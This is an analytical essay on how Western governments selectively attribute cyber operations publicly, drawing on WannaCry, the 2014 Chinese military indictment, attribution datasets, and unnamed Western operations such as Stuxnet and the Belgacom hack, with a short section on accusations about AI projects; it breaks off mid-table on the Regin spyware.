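# One-sided public attribution of cyber operations, and what it implies for accusations about AI projects

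## What public attribution is and what makes it selective

In a public attribution, a government, company or research group openly names the party it holds responsible for an act, usually a cyber operation. A cyber operation uses computer code to steal, alter or destroy information, or to stop systems from working. Western governments have routinely made public attributions since the mid-2010s, mostly against Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. They almost never accuse their own side, even when the evidence is widely known, as with Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges and that most published accounts trace to the United States and Israel.

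People who notice the imbalance may begin to doubt even true accusations, and a government may see little point in restraint if it hears only its own conduct condemned. Both concerns now apply to artificial intelligence as well, because states and companies also trade accusations about it.

### From evidence to a public statement

Investigators start with technical attribution. They link an operation to a hacking group from its code, the servers it ran on and the habits of the people who ran it. Much of this work happens at threat-intelligence firms, companies that investigate hacking groups and sell or publish their findings. Each firm invents its own labels, and the result is confusing. Segal, in *Tracking State-Sponsored Cyber Operations*, an introduction to a database at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, listed nine names for the group behind the hack of the Democratic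 National Committee, among them APT 28, Fancy Bear, Sofacy and Strontium. (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", a skilled and patient group that usually works for a state.)

Political attribution is the judgement that a particular government is responsible for an operation. It needs different evidence from attribution to a group, because code seldom shows who gave the order. Kenny (2020), in *Case studies in the attribution of cyber operations*, reviewed accusations going back to 2007 and complained that official statements often fail to separate the finding that a group carried out the attack from the finding that the group works for a state. Egloff and Smeets (2021), in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, make the same distinction and borrow a scale with ten degrees of state responsibility from the researcher Jason Healey. The lower a case is on that scale, the harder it is to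 accuse the state, which probably had less control over the outcome and can more easily deny involvement.

On 12 May 2017 the WannaCry malware began to spread around the world, encrypting the files on hundreds of thousands of computers and demanding a ransom. On 19 December Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser, blamed North Korea at a White House briefing (*Press Briefing on the Attribution of the WannaCry Malware Attack*, 2017). He told reporters that the hard part was to establish "who is operating the keyboard and on whose behalf". To identify the operators, his analysts had technical links to tools, infrastructure and working methods that they already associated with North Korea. To establish who the operators were working for, they had classified material, which he said he could not share, and a pattern of intermediaries who had done similar jobs for Pyongyang before.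 When a reporter observed that an order from the leadership would not be visible in the code, Bossert agreed, and said the conclusion had taken "gumshoe work" as well as code analysis. The public received the conclusion and a description of the kinds of evidence behind it, but very little of the evidence.

Deciding to name an attacker publicly is a separate step from identifying it, and can come long afterwards. The Hill's *WH: Kim Jong Un behind massive WannaCry malware attack* (2017) notes that the Washington Post had reported in June that the US National Security Agency (NSA) attributed WannaCry to North Korea. The Washington Times (2017) reported that Britain's security minister, Ben Wallace, blamed North Korea in an interview on 27 October, the day auditors published their findings on the damage to British hospitals. The United States did not formally accuse North Korea until December.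 Bossert explained that a mistake would have hurt the country more than speed would have helped it.

Officials have published only outlines of how they take this decision. Rupp and Paulus (2023), in *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, pieced together three national procedures:

- In Germany any of the ministries involved can open the process, either after an incident in German networks or because another state has asked Germany to join an accusation. The intelligence services and the cybersecurity agency collect technical information while the Foreign Office consults allies. The Foreign Office then proposes whether and how to respond, and the ministries decide by consensus.
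- In Australia the foreign affairs and home affairs departments lead. The country's cyber ambassador told a parliamentary committee in 2021 that the process gathers intelligence from partners in the Five Eyes (the signals-intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and aims at proof as close as possible to "beyond reasonable doubt".
- In the United States a Cyber Response Group under a White House chair weighs the options and the public messaging, but the Department of Justice pursues indictments independently.

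In the German and Australian procedures, allies supply evidence or advice before the government decides whether to attribute an operation publicly, and diplomats have a large say in that decision. The decision can therefore be selective even if no one has distorted the evidence.

A government that has reached a political attribution does not have to publish it. It can summon an ambassador, send a formal protest or expel diplomats, and Rupp and Paulus cite reporting that China has long raised its own attributions privately at summits. Officials also leak attributions. In 2019 Reuters quoted five unnamed people who said Australia had concluded that China was behind a hack on its parliament, so the claim became public without the government making it. Rupp and Paulus leave such cases out of their study of official attributions, and anyone who counts accusations has to decide whether to include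 them.

Legal attribution is a further judgement. Under the UN International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state is responsible for what its own organs do (Article 4) and for what others do on its instructions or under its direction or control (Article 8). Kenny matched each accusation in his tables to an article, and placed WannaCry under Article 8. He warned that public information is often not enough to tell whether the evidence would meet the legal threshold, and he found that governments tend to allege violations of international law without specifying them. A prosecutor who charges individual hackers also makes a legal attribution, under domestic law, and it becomes a political one too if the charges tie the defendants to a government.

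### The channels

Governments use four main channels, and the choice affects how much an accuser has to show.

A ministerial statement, or a press briefing like Bossert's, is addressed to the accused state, the public and other governments. Cybersecurity and intelligence agencies issue technical advisories to tell network owners what to look for. These advisories may name the responsible state only in passing, but Rupp and Paulus found that they were the most common channel for public attribution across the United States, Germany, Australia and Japan between 2014 and May 2023. An indictment names people, dates, victims and methods. Sanctions freeze assets or forbid dealings. Of those four countries, only the United States had used indictments or sanctions as its first means of naming a state.

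Governments can attribute one operation through several channels over the years. After the 2017 statements, Britain imposed sanctions on Chosun Expo, an organisation it linked to the hackers behind WannaCry. In February 2021 the United States charged three North Koreans with hacking and fraud offences. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre backed the charges and mentioned the earlier WannaCry attribution in *UK supports US charges against North Korean cyber actors* (2021).

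### From the 2014 indictment to joint statements

Before 2014, states rarely accused one another of hacking in public. Estonia did so in 2007, when it blamed Russian state organs for a flood of traffic that knocked its websites offline, but it then weakened its case by conceding that it had only circumstantial evidence. McKune (2014), in *US Indictment of Chinese Military Hackers*, noted that governments normally raised cyber espionage in confidential, high-level meetings.

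The United States broke with that habit on 19 May 2014, when it charged five officers of Unit 61398 of the Chinese army. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations* listed 31 counts covering 2006 to 2014 and six victims: Westinghouse, SolarWorld's US subsidiaries, U.S. Steel, Allegheny Technologies, Alcoa and a steelworkers' union. The accusation was unusually detailed for one against a foreign army. Prosecutors alleged, for example, that one officer stole pipe designs from Westinghouse in 2010, while the company was building four reactors in China and negotiating with a Chinese state-owned firm. The announcement also included the standard reminder that an indictment is only an accusation.

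Tandon (2014) reported in *US files first charges on hacking, infuriating China* that China summoned the US ambassador and suspended cooperation on cyber issues. Egloff and Smeets interpret the timing as leverage, because the charges became public while the two governments were preparing a presidential summit and pushed cybersecurity up its agenda. In Segal's data, public naming became considerably more common at about the same time, with the United States as the accuser in many of the new cases and China, Russia and Iran as the accused.

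WannaCry opened the next phase, coordinated attribution, in which several governments name the same culprit together or in support of one another. The governments' claims differed. Bossert said the North Korean government had directed the attack. The UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns North Korean actor for WannaCry attacks* (2017) reported that British experts thought it "highly likely" that the Lazarus Group, a set of North Korean hackers, was responsible. Bishop (2017), in *Australia attributes WannaCry ransomware to North Korea*, wrote as foreign minister that Australia could confirm that North Korea had carried out the campaign, citing advice from her intelligence agencies and consultations with allies. Sources also disagree about who took part. Bossert listed Britain, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Japan. Kenny's table leaves out Canada, adds Denmark, and treats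 New Zealand and Japan as supporters only. In 2021, the NCSC counted Canada, New Zealand and Japan among the accusers and Denmark as a supporter.

A long list of accusers is also weaker corroboration than it looks. Bossert said his partners had seen the American analysis, so their agreement was based at least partly on it. Some of the support was independent. Microsoft had traced the attack to hackers affiliated with the North Korean government, and Kenny records similar findings by other firms.

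### Espionage, sabotage and the UN norms

The hackers' aim matters as much as their identity. Espionage copies information, while sabotage damages or disrupts. Every country punishes espionage at home, but Egloff and Smeets point out that international law largely doesn't address it in peacetime and that most states practise it. Sabotage is easier to condemn. In June 2017, a program called NotPetya struck Ukrainian banks, energy companies and government offices, then spread to other European and Russian businesses. It was disguised as a criminal scheme, but its purpose was "principally to disrupt", according to the UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks*. Kenny counts five governments that blamed Russia and eight more that supported them.

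The 2014 indictment relied on a distinction between theft for commercial advantage, which it alleged, and other espionage. The attorney general, Eric Holder, contrasted such theft with fair competition between companies. Washington could therefore condemn China's spying without condemning all espionage. But criminal law follows these categories only loosely, and 14 of the 31 counts accused the officers of sending code with intent to damage a computer.

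The closest thing to an agreed rule on accusations dates from 2015, when UN member states accepted 11 voluntary, non-binding norms for conduct in cyberspace, drafted by the UN Group of Governmental Experts (2015). Under norm (b), states should consider "all relevant information" after an incident, including its wider context, the difficulty of attribution and the extent of the consequences. The same report's points on international law include a more direct statement that accusations that a state has organised or carried out wrongful acts "should be substantiated". The text does not specify how much evidence is enough, or whether the accuser must show it to the public, the accused or anyone else. Rupp and Paulus found that a follow-up report in 2021 listed more factors to weigh, including consultations between the states concerned, but gave little practical guidance on communicating the result.

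Neither passage covers which incidents a state should make public, so a government that substantiates every accusation against its rivals and stays quiet about its friends' operations complies with both.

### Omission and over-accusation

Public attribution is selective when the decision to name a culprit depends on who the culprit is as well as on what was done. One test is to ask whether the accuser would have spoken if a friend had done the same thing and left the same evidence. An uneven record of accusations does not settle that question, because rivals may do more, attackers hide their tracks, and victims keep quiet. In *Contested public attributions of cyber incidents and the role of academia*, Egloff adds that threat-intelligence firms see only part of the activity, that most of them are in Western countries, and that they rarely reveal Western operations.

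Selectivity takes two forms. One is omission, in which an ally's known conduct goes unnamed. The issue came up briefly at the WannaCry briefing. Bossert had said that North Korea had acted "largely unchecked" for more than a decade. A reporter replied that, according to press reports, the United States had used its own capabilities against North Korean nuclear facilities, though nobody would confirm it on the record. Bossert talked about pressure on Pyongyang and neither confirmed nor denied the reports. Other reporters asked whether the NSA shared the blame, because the attackers had exploited a software flaw of the kind the agency was known to stockpile. He rejected that outright. This second exchange was about carelessness rather than omission, since nobody suggested that the NSA had launched WannaCry.

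Over-accusation means accusing a rival on weak evidence or for conduct that the accuser tolerates in others. After hackers cut power in Ukraine in 2015, the US deputy energy secretary blamed Russia, but other US officials then said that the evidence was not airtight and that the government was not ready to attribute the attack. Later official statements did blame Russia. An accusation can therefore be premature and still turn out to be right. Haste alone does not make it selective, and it counts as over-accusation only if the accuser would have demanded better evidence against a friend.

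The Dutch case of 2018 is an example of the other variant. Dutch counter-intelligence officers caught four Russian military intelligence officers in a car outside the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, with equipment for breaking into its network. The evidence was very strong, and included a receipt for a taxi from the officers' barracks to Moscow airport. Yet Egloff and Smeets doubt that the case was a good choice for setting norms, because the NSA is known to have gained deep access to the networks of the United Nations. They suggest that governments should set norms against acts that neither they nor their close allies would want to commit. They also grant that the exposure made more sense as a way to disrupt Russian operations and support Britain after the Salisbury poisoning.

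Critics tend to confuse leaving some states' operations unnamed with accusing a rival on weaker evidence. An omission has no bearing on whether the accusations a government does make are true. North Korea's responsibility for WannaCry, for example, does not depend on what the United States did to North Korean facilities. An accusation is more doubtful, however, if the accuser lowered its standard of evidence for a rival. The remedy for omission is to name more operations, while the remedy for over-accusation is more caution. Both faults are present when a government condemns a rival for something it lets an ally do, and it can restore consistency by naming both or neither. An accused state benefits from the confusion, because a counter-accusation ("you do it too") can then pass for a rebuttal.

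### Accusations about AI projects

An AI project accusation is a public claim that a named state or developer is building, releasing or using AI dangerously or illicitly. There are four kinds of accusation, and each needs different evidence.

Dangerous development means training or running a system without adequate controls. There may be only a risk, with no incident or victim, and the accused organisation holds the proof. Unsafe release means making a model available without sufficient safeguards. Outsiders can often test the model, so the dispute is about what counts as sufficient. Illicit copying means stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) or training a new model on the answers of a competitor's model in breach of that competitor's terms. It most resembles the 2014 indictment because there is a commercial victim and there are records of access, and it raises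 the same further question of whether a government was behind the company. Proving harmful use, such as hacking or deception with the help of AI, requires the usual steps of cyber attribution plus evidence that the AI made a difference.

In a cyber operation, the main dispute is usually over who did it. A developer normally puts its name on what it releases, so with the first two kinds the responsible developer is often known from the start, and the dispute is over whether the conduct was wrong. Where nobody has settled the standard for that conduct, an accuser can easily condemn a rival's laboratory for what it accepts in its own.

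## How uneven the counts of public attributions are

Several research groups keep records of who blames whom for cyber operations. They agree that most accusations come from Western governments and companies, and that most fall on Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. However, they count different things, which affects how much their totals can show about selectivity.

### Incidents, attributions and suspects

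The largest of these collections belongs to the European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), a research consortium that gathers reports daily from more than 220 sources and 600 Twitter accounts. Version 1.3 of EuRepoC's *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents* holds 3,416 incidents that began between 2000 and 2024. It lists attributions in a separate file because one incident can have several, for example from a security firm, a minister and a prosecutor.

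EuRepoC's *Attribution Tracker* covers public attributions since 2022 and counts each one separately, whether it comes from a government, a company, a news outlet or the hackers themselves. Most come from actors in democracies, and more come from the United States than from any other country. Most of the attributions point to China, Iran, North Korea or Russia. The exact percentages depend on the period the user selects.

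These results are weaker evidence about governments than they seem, because most attributions from democracies are technical reports, mainly by cybersecurity companies. Official statements are a distant second. Within the European Union, the largest share comes from Slovakia because one large security company operating there publishes regularly. Some attributions to Russia are claims of responsibility rather than accusations, since criminal and patriotic hackers of Russian origin often take credit for attacks.

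The Council on Foreign Relations tracker, which Segal's essay introduces, counts operations rather than accusations. It lists publicly known state-sponsored operations since 2005 and attributes 77 percent of the suspected operations to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

The pattern also holds when researchers compare several databases. *A Global Analysis of Cyber Threats to the Energy Sector* (Sánchez, Elbez and Hagenmeyer, 2025) compared EuRepoC's incidents with 580 incidents listed by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, and 763 hacking groups in Malpedia, a German malware library. Russia and China were the most common origins and the United States the most common target, although the counts differed a good deal between databases.

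This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because all three databases are based in Germany or the United States and probably draw on much of the same public reporting, so they would share its gaps. Sánchez and colleagues also considered China's national computer emergency team as a source, but had to leave it out because its monthly summaries only separate domestic incidents from cross-border ones. Another weakness is that they used a language model to extract countries from free-text descriptions. The accuracy test they describe, 84 percent on 200 descriptions, checked whether the model recognised energy-related incidents, not whether it identified the right countries.

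### 164 official accusations and none of an ally

Official accusations are the best place to look for selectivity because a government decides whether to make them. Rupp and Paulus collected 164 that the United States, Germany, Australia and Japan published between May 2014 and May 2023. They chose these countries because each had already made many attributions, and they describe all four as part of the "Western" camp. The collection leaves out Britain, a frequent accuser, and every non-Western government.

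An accusation qualified only if it pointed to a particular state. When the Australian prime minister Scott Morrison said that "a sophisticated state-based cyber actor" was targeting Australian organisations, the statement did not qualify, because he named no country. The annex lists each entry with the accuser's own description of the culprit, which makes it possible to sort the entries by accused state:

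| Accuser | Russia | North Korea | China | Iran | Any other state | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 34 | 33 | 20 | 22 | 0 | 109 |
| Germany | 20 | 1 | 9 | 2 | 0 | 32 |
| Australia | 12 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 17 |
| Japan | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 66 | 37 | 35 | 26 | 0 | 164 |

Fifteen entries name only a hacking group, such as APT28 or Snake, and the table lists each under the state usually linked to that group. Without these entries, the totals are 56 for Russia, 36 for North Korea, 31 for China and 26 for Iran.

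The entries contain no accusations against allies or any other state outside the four. The range of suspects is wider in the Council on Foreign Relations tracker, where almost a quarter of the operations are suspected to be the work of other states.

The totals for individual states are much less reliable than the zero, because each entry is a publication and one operation can produce several. On 14 February 2020 US agencies issued seven reports on North Korean malware, and each counts as an accusation. The SolarWinds espionage campaign accounts for at least seven entries (five American, one Australian and one German), and the hacking of Microsoft Exchange email servers for another seven. In the raw totals, the United States appears to accuse North Korea about as often as Russia. If each day counts only once per accused state, that similarity disappears, and the American figures fall to 28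 for Russia, 20 for North Korea, 15 for Iran and 14 for China.

Entries also vary in weight. Germany's domestic intelligence service or its president made 26 of the 32 German attributions, 12 of them in annual reports. A passage in an annual report counts as much as the US indictment of 12 Russian military intelligence officers over the 2016 election. Two of the German entries are European Union declarations. In them, the EU credited the SolarWinds assessment to the United States and complained of Microsoft Exchange activity "undertaken from the territory of China", without blaming the Chinese government. Stricter rules would shrink the collection, but regrouping the entries would not add an ally to it.

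The four governments also differ in which rivals they accuse. Japan has no entry for Russia. Australia has 12 for Russia and two for China, even though unnamed sources told Reuters that Australia held China responsible for the hack on its parliament. Some of the difference reflects who attacks whom. But the Australian case suggests that a government may also avoid accusing a rival when doing so would harm its own interests, so a low count does not always mean a friendly relationship.

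The timing of accusations also suggests that these figures reflect decisions to publish. The annex contains three US accusations for 2019 and 39 for 2020. Hostile activity is unlikely to have risen thirteenfold in a year, although the pandemic and a presidential election gave hackers new targets and officials new reasons to issue warnings. Some accusations also come years after the activity. In July 2021, US agencies published an advisory on a Chinese campaign against gas pipelines from 2011 to 2013.

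### What commercial reports leave out

Governments and researchers rely on what threat-intelligence firms publish. In *A tale of two cybers*, Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay examined what those firms choose to publish. They assembled 700 public reports from 2009 to 2018, 629 from commercial firms and 71 from independent research centres. As a further check, they used records from a helpline that Access Now, a digital rights group, runs for activists and other members of civil society.

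Few of the commercial reports discussed attacks on civil society, and those that did concentrated on prominent victims and attackers. Maschmeyer and colleagues attribute this to the firms' business model. A firm gives away some reports to sell fuller private reports and protection services, so it has reason to publish a technically impressive case with a wealthy or famous victim. Activists can rarely pay for such services. Maschmeyer and colleagues based this explanation on public statements, earlier research and a single formal interview, so the pattern in the 700 reports is better established than the motives behind it.

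Their opening example concerns Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident living in Canada. In October 2018 Citizen Lab, a university research group, revealed that an operator linked to the Saudi government had infected his phone with Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. Abdulaziz had been planning a social media campaign with the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, whom Saudi agents killed in Istanbul the day after the report appeared. Saudi Arabia, a security partner of the United States, is not among the accused in Rupp and Paulus's collection. This absence proves little, because Canada is not one of the four accusers. But the case shows how a partner's operation can stay out of the commercial record when the victim is one person with little money.

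Maschmeyer and colleagues measured a bias in which victims get covered, and it does not always favour Western allies. Of the three neglected campaigns against civil society they traced in detail, two were attributed to China and one to Russia. Better coverage of attacks on activists would therefore add to the public record on the West's rivals as well as its partners. Firms may also avoid exposing their own government's hackers, but that would be a separate source of imbalance.

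### Why the gap could have other causes

An operation enters the count of accusations only if somebody runs it, somebody detects and traces it, and a government names the state responsible. How often each step happens can differ between rivals and allies.

Suppose that rivals run 100 operations in some period and allies run 50. Investigators detect 60 of the rivals' operations, and governments publicly name the culprit in 30 of those. Investigators detect ten of the allies' operations, and governments publicly name the culprit in one.

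The number of accusations is the number of operations, times the share detected, times the share of detected operations that a government names. The ratio of accusations against rivals to accusations against allies is therefore the product of three ratios. In the example, rivals carry out twice as many operations as allies (100 against 50), investigators are three times as likely to detect a rival's operation (60 percent against 20), and governments are five times as likely to name it once it is detected (50 percent against 10). Rivals therefore receive 30 times as many accusations.

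Only the factor of five is selectivity in the sense used here. If governments named allies as readily as rivals, they would make five accusations against allies, and the record would still show a gap of six to one. Very different situations can also produce the same 30 to one, as these invented cases show:

| Case | Rivals: run, detected, named | Allies: run, detected, named | Activity × detection × naming |
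|---|---|---|---|
| All three factors uneven | 100, 60, 30 | 50, 10, 1 | 2 × 3 × 5 |
| Naming is even-handed | 100, 60, 30 | 10, 2, 1 | 10 × 3 × 1 |
| Only naming is uneven | 50, 30, 30 | 50, 30, 1 | 1 × 1 × 30 |

Someone who sees only the accusations cannot tell these cases apart, because the count is consistent with all of them. A defender of Western governments can therefore cite the second row and a critic the third.

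The effect of detection is especially hard to measure, because the mostly Western firms that find operations see attacks on the West better than attacks by it. Maschmeyer and colleagues in effect add another step, in which firms investigate only some threats and publish only some of their findings. When a government relies on these reports, part of the imbalance arises before any official makes a decision.

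### What the public concludes from the count

Citizens see public accusations but not the operations that go undetected or unnamed. In *Why Do States Publicly Attribute Cyber Intrusions?*, Egloff, a cybersecurity researcher at ETH Zurich, separates working out what happened in an intrusion from influencing how others interpret it, and places public attribution in the second category. A government may publicly attribute an intrusion to disrupt a current operation, to show which conduct it objects to, or to help build international law. Some cases suit these purposes better than others, so he advises governments to decide deliberately which intrusions to attribute publicly.

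He also warns that when governments repeatedly name the same states, they give their own public a "skewed baseline of cyber conflict", which may harden hostility towards those states. With the invented figures, a reader who took 30 accusations to one as a measure of activity would think rivals were 30 times as active as allies, when they were only twice as active. The reader would be wrong by a factor of 15 even if all 30 accusations were true.

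Egloff bases the warning on his earlier research and calls the effect on hostility only a possibility. Maschmeyer and colleagues see a similar distortion among specialists. Russia's use of hacked material and social media to interfere in the 2016 US election surprised many scholars and officials, and Maschmeyer and colleagues suggest that commercial reports had led them to watch for attacks on infrastructure and large-scale espionage instead. That is plausible, but the argument does not rule out other reasons for the surprise.

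### How far the official record narrows the explanations

The official record is more informative than the invented example in one respect, because it contains no accusations of allies. At the example's ratio of 30 to one, 164 accusations of rivals would come with five or six of allies. With the same activity and detection but even-handed naming, the ratio would be six to one, and there would be about 27 accusations of allies. Several entries often concern the same operation, so they are not independent and the expected numbers should be lower. Still, an even-handed government would accuse no allies only if it knew of very few allied operations or thought that those it knew of did not deserve an accusation.

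The imbalance arises partly because governments speak up for their own victims and their allies seldom attack them. But some accusations in the annex concern attacks on other countries. In February 2020 the United States and Australia blamed Russian military intelligence for operations against Georgia, and two years later they blamed it for operations against Ukraine. In September 2022 the White House blamed Iran for an attack on Albania. These governments are therefore willing to make accusations on behalf of others, at least when the victim is a partner and the culprit is a rival. The collection contains no case in which they accused an ally on behalf of another country.

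To measure bias in naming, researchers would need to take operations that investigators had traced with similar confidence and check which ones a government named. EuRepoC's data could support part of this work, because its attribution file records company reports and official statements about the same incident. The results would still miss operations that nobody outside government has traced. Few Western operations are well documented, but in those cases there is little doubt about detection, so it is easier to see whether governments chose to name the attacker or stay silent.

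## Western operations that became known but were not officially named

Stuxnet and the British hack of Belgacom, Belgium's largest telecommunications company, are among the best-documented cyber operations by Western states. Journalists, security researchers and leaked documents exposed both in enough detail to show who knew what and when, and which governments spoke publicly about them.

### Stuxnet

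At Natanz, Iran enriched uranium in thousands of centrifuges, tall cylinders that spin very fast. The plant's control computers had no connection to the internet, so the attackers had to bring the Stuxnet worm in on USB drives. *How Stuxnet changed cyber warfare, and why it still matters* (Gupta) reports that they began with five companies that supplied parts to Natanz and often sent staff there. Stuxnet looked for the Siemens software that programs the small industrial computers controlling the centrifuges. It recorded normal readings for days. Then, at intervals, it altered the valve pressure and the speed of the centrifuges while playing the recorded readings back to the operators, so they saw nothing wrong.

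The attackers wanted the centrifuges to fail gradually, in a way the engineers could not explain. In *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, the journalist Zetter describes the aim as slowing enrichment long enough to bring Iran back to negotiations. In her chronology, the developers registered internet addresses for their control servers in November 2005 and ran a sabotage test in the United States in early 2006. President George W. Bush authorised the operation after seeing the results. A Dutch agent installed the worm on machines in Iran in the autumn of 2007.

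Nobody outside the operation detected the worm for about three years. In June 2010 Sergey Ulasen, a malware specialist in Belarus, identified it after it had spread beyond Natanz and begun crashing other computers. The journalist Brian Krebs made the discovery public in July. Suspicion fell on the United States and Israel, and Iranian officials accused both.

In June 2012 the New York Times published an account by its reporter David Sanger, which convinced most observers that the United States and Israel had built the Stuxnet worm. *Stuxnet's origins decoded*, by the law professor Fidler (2012), summarised it within days. According to that summary, the two countries built the worm under the code name "Olympic Games", the operation began under President Bush, and President Obama continued it even after the worm escaped and spread to computers around the world.

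Fidler also wrote that although commentators often called Stuxnet cyberwar, few governments, if any, behaved as if it had been an act of war. Silence from Western governments was not unusual in 2010 or 2012, but it is harder to explain after 2014, when they were regularly blaming rivals for cyber operations. Some may have approved of an operation that slowed Iran's nuclear programme without bombing it, so Stuxnet is a poor case for separating loyalty to an ally from agreement with what the ally did.

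Official language has hardly changed since. In July 2025 a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives held a hearing to mark 15 years since Stuxnet's discovery. The committee chairman, Andrew Garbarino, said the worm "was used against Iran's nuclear program" and had reportedly destroyed 1,000 centrifuges. In the text published by the House Committee on Homeland Security, *Chairman Garbarino Delivers Opening Statement in Hearing to Evaluate Cyber Threats* (2025), he never says who used it, though he blames hackers affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guard for recent attacks on industrial systems in American water and healthcare. A year later no government had openly claimed the worm, according to WTOP News' *America 250* (2026).

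The recent disclosures have come from reporters and security firms. On 8 January 2024 the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant identified Erik van Sabben, a 36-year-old Dutchman, as the man who released Stuxnet inside the plant. According to NL Times' *Dutch man sabotaged Iranian nuclear program without Dutch government's knowledge*, the Dutch intelligence and security service, the AIVD, had recruited him, but Dutch politicians knew nothing about the operation. NL Times dates his part to 2008, a year later than Zetter does. De Volkskrant's article started an argument in the Netherlands about how much the intelligence services had known and whether they had properly informed ministers or parliament. Erasmus University Rotterdam's *The Stuxnet Operation* contends that the services are unlikely to have acted independently. If de Volkskrant is right, the Netherlands, which publicly exposed four Russian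 officers in The Hague in 2018, had earlier taken part in a far more destructive operation through its own agent.

Another piece of sabotage from the same period came to light in 2026. The malware Fast16, compiled in August 2005 according to a timestamp in its code, interfered with engineering programs that can simulate the explosives around a uranium core. Symantec's *Fast16* reports that the malware acted only when the density of the simulated material exceeded 30 grams per cubic centimetre, which uranium can reach only when an implosion compresses it. It then showed the engineers false figures, so that a working design seemed to fail. Zetter reports that nuclear experts were certain the target was Iran, though the physicist David Albright told her that he could not entirely exclude North Korea or Syria. She thinks the United States, Israel or another ally probably made the malware, partly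 because a hacking tool stolen from the NSA contains a reference to it.

Two American firms, Symantec and SentinelOne, published the technical work on Fast16, and SecurityWeek's *Pre-Stuxnet Sabotage Malware ‘Fast16’ Linked to US-Iran Cyber Tensions* reports that SentinelOne found evidence of possible American origin. So Western firms sometimes expose operations that seem to be their own side's. But the code had been compiled more than 20 years earlier, and publication was unlikely to disrupt a current operation.

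### What Belgium found out about Belgacom

An email server at Belgacom began to malfunction in the summer of 2012, and staff thought the fault was routine. When the problem returned in June 2013, the company's security team found malware disguised as Microsoft software. Belgacom, which was majority-owned by the Belgian state, filed a complaint with a federal prosecutor in July. Police, military intelligence and the domestic secret service set up a joint investigation called Trinity, and the company hired Fox-IT, a Dutch security firm, to help.

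The Intercept's *How U.K. Spies Hacked a European Ally and Got Away With It* (2018) reconstructs the case from interviews with five people close to it and from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. The attackers worked for GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency. They lured Belgacom engineers to a fake LinkedIn site, infected their computers and stole credentials for the most sensitive parts of the network, which they entered in stages during 2011. Belgacom's subsidiary BICS carried phone and data traffic for operators in many countries, and Belgacom's customers included NATO, the European Commission and the European Parliament. VRT NWS's *Britain’s GCHQ hacked Belgacom’s computers* reported that the agency had intercepted communications of NATO, the EU and hundreds of telecom providers.

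In late August 2013 the malware began to delete itself, but the investigators had already made copies. They followed the stolen data to rented servers in India, the Netherlands, Indonesia and Romania. The rental companies gave them the customers' names and addresses, but the customers did not exist, and one address in Germany belonged to a theatre.

In September 2013 Der Spiegel published Snowden documents that described a GCHQ unit's attack on three Belgacom engineers. Dawn's *Belgian probe implicates Britain in phone spying* (2018) reports that the Belgian prime minister, Elio di Rupo, called the hack a "violation" and promised "the appropriate steps" if investigators confirmed high-level involvement by a foreign country.

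The investigators wanted their own proof. They found that the attackers had paid for some servers with anonymous prepaid cards bought in Britain, several of them in Kent. The malware contained the words "Daredevil" and "Warriorpride", which appear in the Snowden documents as names for a GCHQ and NSA hacking tool. The Intercept's sources still considered this too circumstantial. The investigators added the leaked documents to the case file but did not treat them as direct evidence, because they came from the press and were partly redacted. Snowden could have authenticated them, but a senior prosecutor rejected asking him to testify, arguing that it would offend the United States, whose help Belgium needed against Islamist terrorism. Europol, the EU's police agency, refused to help, saying it did not investigate member states.

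The prosecutors reported to Belgium's National Security Council in 2018, and someone leaked the confidential report to the newspaper De Standaard. Hope's *British intelligence hacked Belgacom then sabotaged investigation* summarises its findings. The prosecutors regarded British intelligence as the main actor, and had traced the remote installation of the spyware to three internet addresses in Britain that seemed to belong to front companies. When they asked Britain who was behind those companies, it refused to help, citing its sovereignty, security and public order. Both countries were then in the EU, and the prosecutors called the hack exceptional between member states. According to the South China Morning Post's *Belgium condemns UK over refusal to cooperate with inquiry*, the report also suggested that British ministers had probably ordered the spying.

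Di Rupo's condition now seemed nearly fulfilled. Charles Michel, by then prime minister, made no comment. The justice minister confirmed receiving the report but did not discuss its findings. *Belgium — State-Owned Telecom Giant Hacked by British Intelligence* (2018), a post on the blog Intel Today, quotes a Brussels Times report that prosecutors had advised dropping the case because they lacked admissible evidence against particular individuals. The Intercept's sources had expected the same outcome seven months earlier, with no charges, sanctions or compensation. Britain has never publicly acknowledged a role.

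Lack of admissible evidence would explain why prosecutors charged nobody, but the government could still have named Britain. The United States had blamed North Korea for WannaCry while keeping most of its evidence secret. Far more of the case against Britain was public, as Belgium had its prosecutors' conclusion, forensic traces pointing to Britain and the attacker's own documents in the newspapers. Belgium could at least have said as much about Britain as the EU, on behalf of all its members, said about China in 2021 over the Microsoft Exchange hack.

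Belgium may have complained in private, which The Intercept considers likely. The Intercept used British freedom-of-information law to obtain records of several meetings held after the operation was exposed, including one in Brussels between the British ambassador and a federal prosecutor who was overseeing the case. In January 2016 Alexander De Croo, the minister responsible for telecoms, wondered aloud whether Belgian intelligence had agreed to the operation. The prosecutors later concluded that the government and its security services had known nothing about it.

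### What security firms knew about Regin

The spyware in Belgacom's network became publicly known as Regin in November 2014. Symantec announced the discovery of Regin on 23 November, and the next day The Intercept linked it to the attacks on Belgacom and EU institutions. One piece of evidence was a sample that someone in Belgium had uploaded to VirusTotal, a website that checks files for malware, on 21 June 2013, the same date Belgacom's head of security had given for the discovery of the attack.

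Several firms already had Regin in their files. The security specialist Schneier, in *Antivirus Companies Should Be More Open About Their Government Malware Discoveries*, pieced together what they had known:

| Firm | What it had before November 2014 | What it published before then |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Detected and removed Regin from 2011 | Encyclopedia entries with no description |
| F-Secure | Detected and removed it from 2011, and had tracked it for years | No report |
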